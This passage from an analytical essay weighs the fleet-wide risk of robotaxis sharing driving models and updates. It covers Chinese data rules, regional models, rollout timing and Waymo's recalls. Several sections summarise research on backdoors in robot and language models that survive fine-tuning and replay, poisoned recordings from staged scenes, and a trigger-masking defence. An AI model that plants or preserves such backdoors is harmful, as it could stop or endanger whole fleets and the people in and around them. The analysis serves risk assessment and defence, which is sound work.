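Chinese law limits how freely an operator can pool its recordings. Companies need official approval and a map review to send geographic data abroad, according to Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle*. Tesla has kept its Chinese data in Shanghai since 2021 and had more than 30 billion kilometres of recorded driving there by the end of 2025. But the Shanghai site lacked the computing power for large-scale training, so Tesla still trained its core models mainly in the US, as ChinaEVHome's *Tesla China Deploys Local AI Data Center, Urgently Hires AI Scientists* (2026) reports.

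On 4 December 2026 Tesla began releasing an assisted-driving upgrade in China. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) describes it as part of a "China-specific" product. The driver must supervise it at all times. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) reports that the upgrade is based on Full Self-Driving (FSD), the system Tesla sells elsewhere. TechNode also reports that Tesla opened a training centre in Lingang, a district of Shanghai, in February 2026 and is working with Baidu on maps that comply with Chinese rules.

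林 (2026) reports in *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* that owners in China received FSD version 14. The name suggests, but does not prove, that Tesla adapted a base model from the US. If so, the barrier works mainly in one direction. A poisoned recording from Shanghai would stay in China unless Tesla sent the retrained weights abroad, but a fault in the American base model would have entered China with the weights. The same export rules would presumably make it hard for a Chinese robotaxi company to train a European model on recordings from Wuhan.

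### Four cities and four models

Even where nothing forces a split, an operator with several models has to decide where to run each one. Suppose it has four models and 1,000 cars in each of four cities. It could give each city its own model or mix all four models within every city. If one model fails and stops every car that runs it, the better choice depends on how many stopped cars a city can clear before they block too many streets.

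| | One model per city | All four models in every city |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that stop | 1,000 in one city | 250 in each of four cities |
| If a city can clear 300 | One city overwhelmed, with 700 cars left | No city overwhelmed |
| If a city can clear 200 | One city overwhelmed, with 800 cars left | Four cities overwhelmed, with 50 cars left in each |

If each city can clear 300 cars, mixing is clearly safer. If each can clear only 200, mixing overwhelms four cities instead of one, but it leaves a total of 200 cars in the road, compared with 800 without mixing. An operator who cares about total delay might still prefer to mix, but a government that wants at least three cities to keep working normally would not.

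When only one city is in trouble, the other three can send their crews, which narrows the gap. If all the crews arrived in time and each city's crews could clear 300 cars, together they could clear all 1,000. If each city's crews could clear only 200, 200 cars would be left in the road, the same total as with mixing. But crews from Atlanta can't reach Phoenix in an evening, so this works only for cities close together.

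The table covers only the case where one model fails, but an attacker can cause several to fail. In a mixed city where each model learns from the cars that run it, one staged scene can enter all four sets of training data, so a local attacker might stop all 4,000 cars. With one model per city, trained only on that city's recordings, the same attacker could stop only 1,000. This is the main advantage of assigning models by region rather than mixing them within cities.

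Giving each region its own model does little to protect the city where the attacker is working, because every car there runs the corrupted model. An operator could reduce that danger by training each model on one city's recordings and then running it in a quarter of the cars in every city. With four cities of 1,000 cars each, a scene staged in Phoenix would then stop 250 cars in Phoenix and 250 in each of the other cities. However, three quarters of the cars in each city would be running a model that had not been trained on that city's roads.

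### Whether fine-tuning removes an inherited fault

Regional models that start from one base model can all inherit its faults. Fine-tuning on clean local data might remove those faults. Zhou and colleagues tested this on three robot models in simulation and on a physical arm. They compared BadVLA, an earlier backdoor, with one they designed to survive fine-tuning. The scores below are again roughly the share of otherwise successful runs that the trigger caused to fail.

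| Robot model | BadVLA after clean fine-tuning | New backdoor after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, in simulation | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, in simulation | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, in simulation | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA, on a physical arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

Fine-tuning changes some parts of a network much more than others, so a fault in the parts that barely change can survive it. In the OpenVLA simulations, the model with the backdoor completed 95% of its tasks when the trigger was absent, compared with 96.4% for an unpoisoned model, so users would have had little reason to suspect a fault. Compressing the camera images, adding noise to them and resetting up to a fifth of the network's components all left the backdoor's score above 87%.

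The result on the physical arm is less certain than the others because even the unpoisoned arm completed only 29% of its tasks. Still, when asked to knock an object over, the arm with the new backdoor succeeded in 44% of runs without the trigger and only 8% with it.

How much this matters for a fleet depends on who corrupts the base model. An attacker needs full control of that model to plant the new, lasting backdoor. The classic backdoor, planted by poisoning data, scored only 7.8%. Suppose the two backdoors' scores applied to the cars in the four cities, each city had its own fine-tuned model, and every car met the trigger. The new backdoor would stop about 3,800 of the 4,000 cars, so the regional models would give almost no protection. The classic one would stop about 310, or fewer than 80 in each city, which even a city that can clear only 200 could handle.

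These robots moved objects on a table, and driving models may behave differently. Fine-tuning may also remove less of a hidden fault as the base driving model improves, because a model that already drives well almost everywhere needs only small local changes, which are less likely to overwrite the fault. Waymo reports that it finds fewer local peculiarities with each new city.

An operator could instead try to block the trigger while the machine is running. *TrustVLA* (2026) describes a defence that looks for the part of the camera image acting as a trigger and paints over it. In simulation, it cut the success of planted backdoors from over 99% to between 0.4% and 24%, and the robots again completed 61% to 91% of their tasks with the trigger in view. When the researchers varied the look, size and position of the BadVLA trigger, the backdoor succeeded at most about 9% of the time. The defence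 doesn't rely on fine-tuning to erase the backdoor, so it could protect every region from a fault in the base model. But if every car used it, a trigger that got past it in one region would probably get past it in the others.

### Several companies on one base model

Competing companies can also inherit the same fault if they build on the same base model. Anyone can download and adapt an openly released model such as OpenVLA. Suppose three companies each run 1,000 robotaxis in one city, and all three started from the same open driving model. A fault that survived fine-tuning could then stop all 3,000 cars. A regulator who counted cars by company would miss this shared risk.

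Licensing can have a similar effect. Wayve licenses its driving system to carmakers and gives them tools to customise it for their own vehicles and brands, according to OTPP, a Canadian pension fund. If the customised versions keep most of the original weights, cars from several brands could have the same fault.

Testing each company's model separately may not reveal that the models share a base model or teacher. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained their most varied group of digit-reading networks on labels from one teacher, each network was about as easy to attack as before, but it took far fewer distinct attacks to defeat 85% of the group. So it would make sense for a regulator to ask each company which base model or teacher it used.

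### What each region loses by learning alone

Keeping a region's recordings to itself keeps its lessons there too. Suppose a model needs $k$ recordings of a hazard to learn it, and the cars in each of $m$ cities record it $r$ times a year. The time to learn it is

$$t_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{k}{mr} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{separate}} = \frac{k}{r}$$

If a model needs 40 recordings of a hazard to learn it, and each of four cities produces ten a year, a model trained on all the recordings learns the hazard in one year, while separate models take four. With separate models, the fleet also goes through 160 encounters with the hazard, instead of 40, before every model has learned it, and each encounter could lead to a crash.

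The delay is worse when a hazard is common in one place and rare elsewhere. If one city records it 37 times a year and the other three record it once each, a pooled model still learns it in a year. With separate models, each of those three would need 40 years. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands, so this could be a frequent problem.

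Wayve's results also support pooling data across regions. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports that training on data from the UK, the US and Germany improved Wayve's model in every region more than local data alone did. After training on 500 additional hours of American data, collected over eight weeks, the model performed nearly as well on American roads as on British ones. This suggests that local adaptation takes little data and time, at least for a company with a strong base model. But the figures come from Wayve, which sells a general model, and James gives no crash rates.

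Separate training would hurt regions with little data the most. Waymo's drivers covered tens of thousands of miles in London, less than 0.1% of the 170 million driverless miles the company had recorded in the US by then. A model trained from scratch on the London miles alone would almost certainly drive much worse. It could also be easier to poison, since the lethal dose conjecture implies that a smaller training set can tolerate fewer bad records. Separate training is therefore realistic only for regions with a lot of data. A new city's model would probably have to start from a shared base model and could inherit its faults.

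Regional models also make a fleet less flexible. If Los Angeles needs 200 extra cars for a large event, the operator can send them from Phoenix but must load the Los Angeles model before they carry passengers. A car that crosses a regional boundary during a trip would have to switch models while moving or transfer its passengers to another car. However, if the Phoenix model failed, the operator could load the Atlanta model as a backup, provided it had already tested that model in Phoenix.

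Every adaptation needs its own testing, on top of the mileage needed to validate each model. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at something the base model did well, so the base model's test results don't carry over automatically. Local features also need their own tests. According to TechNode, Tesla's Chinese release can handle junctions, roundabouts and motorway ramps, but drivers have to take over at toll stations.

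An operator could recover some of the lost lessons by sharing descriptions instead of recordings. If cars in Phoenix misjudge a pickup that a tow truck is pulling at an angle, engineers in Atlanta could build the same scene in their own simulator and train their model on it. The simulated scene would not include an odd sticker from the Phoenix recording unless someone mistook the sticker for part of the hazard. This works only for hazards that someone in Phoenix has noticed and understood, whereas a model trained on pooled recordings can also learn from details nobody has described.

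## Changing how often and how fast the fleet updates

A fleet that uses one model still has two versions on the road while an update is spreading. An operator can slow the rollout so that a fault in the new version appears while many cars still have the old one. This is much cheaper than training several models, but it delays repairs and does little against a fault that takes a long time to appear.

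Update cadence combines the issue interval, which is the time between new versions, and the rollout time, which is how long a version takes to reach every machine. An operator could issue a version every four weeks and install it everywhere overnight, or issue one a year and roll it out over three months.

If updates start four weeks apart and each takes 13 days to roll out, the fleet runs a mix of two versions a little under half the time. Even then, the mix is often lopsided. If the rollout is steady, two cars picked at random on a random day of the rollout have a two in three chance of running the same version. Cars still on the old version also avoid only the faults that the update introduces.

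### How far a bad update gets

Suppose an update spreads evenly over $T$ days to $N$ vehicles, so that $Ns/T$ of them have it after $s$ days. A vehicle-day is one vehicle in use for one day. After $t$ days, the total use of the new version in vehicle-days is

$$\int_0^t \frac{Ns}{T}\,ds = \frac{Nt^2}{2T}$$

If engineers notice the fault after $E$ vehicle-days and halt the rollout at once, this total equals $E$, which gives $t = \sqrt{2ET/N}$. The exposed share $e$ is the fraction of the rollout completed by then, $t/T$:

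$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{NT}}$$

up to a maximum of 1. When the update is a repair, a vehicle waits $T/2$ days for it on average, so the fleet spends $NT/2$ vehicle-days on the old fault. The table takes $N = 4{,}000$ and $E = 2{,}000$.

| Rollout time | Engineers notice a new fault after | Exposed share | Vehicle-days on the old fault, if the update is a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 100% | 2,000 |
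| 4 days | 2 days | 50% | 8,000 |
| 16 days | 4 days | 25% | 32,000 |
| 64 days | 8 days | 12.5% | 128,000 |

The wait for repairs grows in proportion to $T$, but the exposed share falls only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Halving the share therefore quadruples the wait.

The trade-off looks better if harm grows with the square of the number of cars that fail together, as it did in the towing example. A rollout 16 times as long exposes a quarter as many cars, so it cuts the harm from a bad update to a sixteenth but makes repairs 16 times slower. Whether the reduced harm outweighs the slower repairs depends on how often updates introduce serious faults and how often they fix them. Many releases probably carry both the risk of a new fault and the risk of a delayed repair, since repairing one behaviour may change others.

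A larger fleet gathers evidence faster. With a 13-day rollout and the same $E$, a fault would reach 28% of a 4,000-car fleet but only 12% of a 20,000-car fleet. The larger fleet would still have more cars exposed, about 2,500 compared with 1,100.

Instead of spreading the updates evenly, the operator could update 250 cars, wait eight days, and then update the other 3,750 in a single day. The total wait for repairs, about 31,900 vehicle-days, is almost the same as with the 16-day rollout. But the first 250 cars accumulate 2,000 vehicle-days by the end of the eight days, so a fault that takes 2,000 vehicle-days to notice affects only 6% of the fleet instead of 25%.

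This plan depends on a good guess about $E$. If the fault takes 2,500 vehicle-days to notice, the operator will have already begun the fast stage, and the fault will reach 49% of the fleet, compared with 28% under the even spread. The first group also has to encounter the conditions that expose the fault. If all 250 cars are in Phoenix, the operator may learn little about how the update performs in San Francisco's fog.

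### What Waymo's repairs took

Waymo wrote in 2023 that its updates "come out like clockwork", without giving the interval, and that a single release could sometimes fix a problem from only a couple of weeks earlier. Its recall documents give more specific figures for rollout time.

According to Waymo, the tow-truck repair went out between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. The filings with NHTSA show that the school-bus repair went out from 5 to 17 November 2025 and the repair for freeway work zones from 16 to 29 June 2026. The vehicle-days in the table are calculated as if each repair reached vehicles at a steady rate.

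| Repair | First known failure to start of rollout | Rollout time | Average wait during rollout | Vehicle-days of waiting during rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup (444 cars) | 9 days | 23 days | 11.5 days | 5,100 |
| School buses (3,067 cars) | 44 days | 12 days | 6 days | 18,400 |
| Freeway work zones (3,871 cars) | 66 days | 13 days | 6.5 days | 25,200 |

Waymo now updates almost nine times as many cars in little more than half the time. But in the two later cases, finding the cause and building the repair took far longer than distributing it. The average car received the school-bus repair about 50 days after the first known failure. Installing it everywhere in one day would have reduced that to about 44.5 days. At Waymo's citation rate of one per 13,000 vehicle-days, the rollout itself would account for one or two more illegal passes.

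Long gaps between releases can delay repairs further. If versions come out every four weeks and a repair has to wait for the next one, that adds two weeks on average. Waymo avoided this delay with the school-bus repair. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to send the change "outside of the normal software release cadence", and the rollout began six days later.

An operator can also make a slow repair safer by stopping the cars from doing whatever exposes the fault. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May 2026 and began to resume it on 25 June, so for most of that period the delay reduced its freeway trips without putting cars into work zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo halted freeway driving again in November, across the US, while it worked on a repair for a fault involving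 closed lanes.

Waymo's other recall filed that day concerned hand signals at junctions. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November, nearly two weeks before the filing. Its cars can't avoid hand signals and school buses as easily as freeways, because both can appear on ordinary streets.

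These calculations assume that the repair works. Waymo's co-chief executive, Mawakana, said the school-bus release was not a total fix because each encounter with a bus is different, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In its November recall query, NHTSA set out to find what caused the incidents after the repair. If some of them had the same cause as the earlier ones, the true delay was much longer than the rollout.

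### Faults that outlast the rollout

The formula gives an exposed share below 100% only if the rollout lasts longer than $2E/N$ days. For rare faults, that can be longer than any operator would accept.

Most of Waymo's fleet already had the release with the school-bus fault when the first known failure came on 22 September 2025, according to the filing. If the release spread evenly from 20 August to 15 September, the cars had driven about 60,000 vehicle-days with it by then. At that value of $E$, any rollout to the 3,067 cars shorter than 39 days would have exposed the whole fleet. Limiting exposure to half the fleet would have required a rollout of more than five months, and repairs sent at the same pace would have taken 11 weeks to reach the average car.

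A rollout can also finish before a rare fault shows up, just by chance. Updating 4,000 cars at an even pace over 13 days produces 26,000 vehicle-days on the new version. At the school-bus rate, that would lead to two citations on average, but about one such rollout in seven would finish with none. A single citation might not halt the rollout either, since engineers would first have to connect it with the new version. Waymo identified the school-bus fault after noticing an increased rate of such events.

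A backdoor can be even worse, because ordinary driving may never expose it. If the trigger is an image that the attacker has not yet displayed, a million vehicle-days without a failure are no evidence that the backdoor is absent. $E$ is then effectively unlimited, and the faulty version reaches every car whether the rollout takes one day or 60, although a slower rollout delays the date when the attacker can hit the whole fleet.

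Suppose a backdoor stays in the fleet for a year and something triggers it on a random day. Even with a 16-day rollout, an average of about 98% of the fleet is exposed over that year. An attacker who can choose the day will wait until the whole fleet is exposed. Accidental faults can also stay dormant, as the mismatch in CrowdStrike's program did for almost five months.

Even if new versions came out so often that none reached every car before the next replaced it, the whole fleet could still fail together, because successive versions could all have learned the same backdoor.

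### Whether retraining removes the poison

Frequent retraining could help if each round weakens the backdoor. Suppose every retraining on clean data halves the chance that the trigger works. A trigger that works 90% of the time at first would work less than 3% of the time after five rounds, which take five weeks with weekly versions and about five months with monthly ones. The weekly schedule would therefore give the attacker much less time to wait for a good moment.

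Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested how well backdoors survive repeated retraining. They used three small language models, with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, that classified text as positive or negative. The backdoor made the models refuse to answer when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers then retrained the models on clean examples of the same task, and then on programming and mathematics problems.

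After the first round, the success rate of a simple backdoor planted through poisoned data had fallen from 87% to 4% in one model and from 46% to zero in another, but was still 70% in the smallest. The team's own backdoor worked at least 99% of the time in all three models after both rounds. They had searched for a trigger for which training would adjust the model in much the same direction as it does for the clean task, so training on the clean task also strengthened the backdoor.

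How the models retained old skills also mattered. Engineers often use replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into new training so the model does not forget them. Another method is to freeze some of the weights. Cui and colleagues compared the two methods on the largest model after it had learned the new tasks.

| Retraining method | Accuracy on the original task | Success of the backdoor |
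|---|---|---|
| New tasks only | 81% | 67% |
| New tasks with replay | 88% | 100% |
| New tasks with some weights frozen | 95% | 100% |

Replay brought the backdoor back to full strength, even though all the replayed examples were clean. *BadGCL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for models that learn from graphs (networks of linked items). It derives an upper limit on the backdoor's error that depends on how well the model keeps its original skill on clean data, so an update that preserves this skill tends to preserve the backdoor. Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, warn that attackers can exploit replay in the same way in connected devices and industrial machines.

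A driving fleet almost certainly needs some form of replay, because its cars must not forget how to handle a burning vehicle while they learn about London's sirens. But none of these studies tested a driving policy, and the attackers in the language-model experiments controlled the model before its release and could tune the trigger to it. A dishonest supplier of a base model could do the same, but someone who stages a scene at a junction could not.

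A more likely way for the junction attacker's backdoor to last is that the operator keeps the poisoned recordings. If each new version is trained on everything the fleet has ever recorded, every training run includes them. Adding clean recordings may not help, since in the language-model experiments of Souly and colleagues the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor in the earlier example would then stay near 90% however often the operator retrained.

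The operator could discard recordings after a year to remove poisoned ones from the training pool. Until then, the poisoned recordings could affect every new version, whether the operator releases 12 that year or 52. Discarding old recordings would also remove rare scenes. If the fleet records a hazard ten times a year and a model needs 40 recordings to learn it, a model trained on only one year's recordings would not learn it.

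### When going back helps

Once engineers find a fault, the quickest remedy may be a rollback, which means reinstalling an earlier version. It needs no new training, and the operator already knows how that version behaves on the road. But it works only if an earlier version lacks the fault.

Waymo could have returned to an earlier version without the fault in one of three recalls, but apparently not in the other two. The school-bus failures began with the release of 20 August 2025, so the version before it did not have that fault. Going back would have undone any other improvements in the August release, and Waymo sent a new release instead. For the towed pickup, NHTSA (2024) lists all software released before 20 December 2023 as affected. The freeway recall covers software going back to March 2022.

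With a dormant backdoor, the last clean version may be very old. Suppose poisoned recordings entered the pool in March, the operator issued a version every month, and the attacker used the trigger in September. Every version since March would have the backdoor. Going back to the February version would remove it but also undo seven months of repairs. The old version may not work with cars or maps the operator has introduced since then.

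If engineers can reproduce the trigger in simulation, they can find the last clean version fairly easily. They test a version from the middle of the archive, then search the earlier or later half in the same way, depending on the result. With 16 possible starting points for the fault, four tests are enough if the fault stayed in every version after it first appeared. But the operator must have kept the old versions and the software needed to run them.

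A rollback also leaves the poisoned recordings in the pool. If the operator resumes training without removing them, the next version can learn the backdoor again, and the fleet will have it again within one issue interval. Engineers who know the trigger can search for recordings that contain it. If they don't know it, they may have to delete everything from the suspected place and period, including good recordings of rare scenes. Even that requires records of where each training example came from and which versions used it. If the fault came from a base model, they would have to replace that model as well.

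### Keeping some cars a version behind

During a rollout, the fleet runs a mix of versions for only a few days or weeks. An operator could make the mix permanent by always keeping, say, a quarter of the cars one version behind. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, a fault introduced in the latest version could then affect at most 3,000.

This protection lasts for one interval between updates. If updates come every four weeks, the older group receives the faulty version four weeks after the rest, so a backdoor that stays dormant for two months will be in both groups when it activates. Keeping the older group five versions behind would protect against a longer dormant period, but those 1,000 cars would then lack about five months of fixes.

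Keeping a group of vehicles even one version behind substantially increases its exposure to known faults. Each repair reaches that group 28 days late, which adds 28,000 vehicle-days of running with a known fault. The whole fleet accumulates only slightly more during a 16-day rollout.

If Waymo had used this arrangement in 2025, a quarter of its cars would have received the faulty school-bus release in mid-October instead of mid-September. Waymo's committee did not approve the repair until 30 October, by which time those cars would probably have had the fault too. If Waymo had also delayed the repair, they would have kept the fault for four weeks after the other cars were repaired. The delay protects the older group only if engineers recognise a problem during it and withhold the bad version.

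Sending urgent repairs to both groups at once could improve this arrangement, but engineers would have to adapt each repair to two versions and test it in both, because the school-bus fault showed that a feature can behave differently after another part of the software changes. A repair sent to every car at once can also give every car a new fault, which the separate versions were meant to prevent.

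Keeping a group of cars on the older version lets engineers compare two versions on the same streets over the same weeks, which a short rollout can't do. In autumn 2025, a rise in school-bus violations could have come from the new release or from the start of the school year. If violations had risen only among the updated cars, the release would have been the more likely cause.

It would still be hard to tell whether an update had caused a rare fault. At the rate of Waymo's citations, 3,000 updated cars would receive six or seven citations in four weeks. If the older version had the same fault, the 1,000 cars still running it would receive about two, but there would be roughly a one in nine chance that they received none and the older version looked safe.
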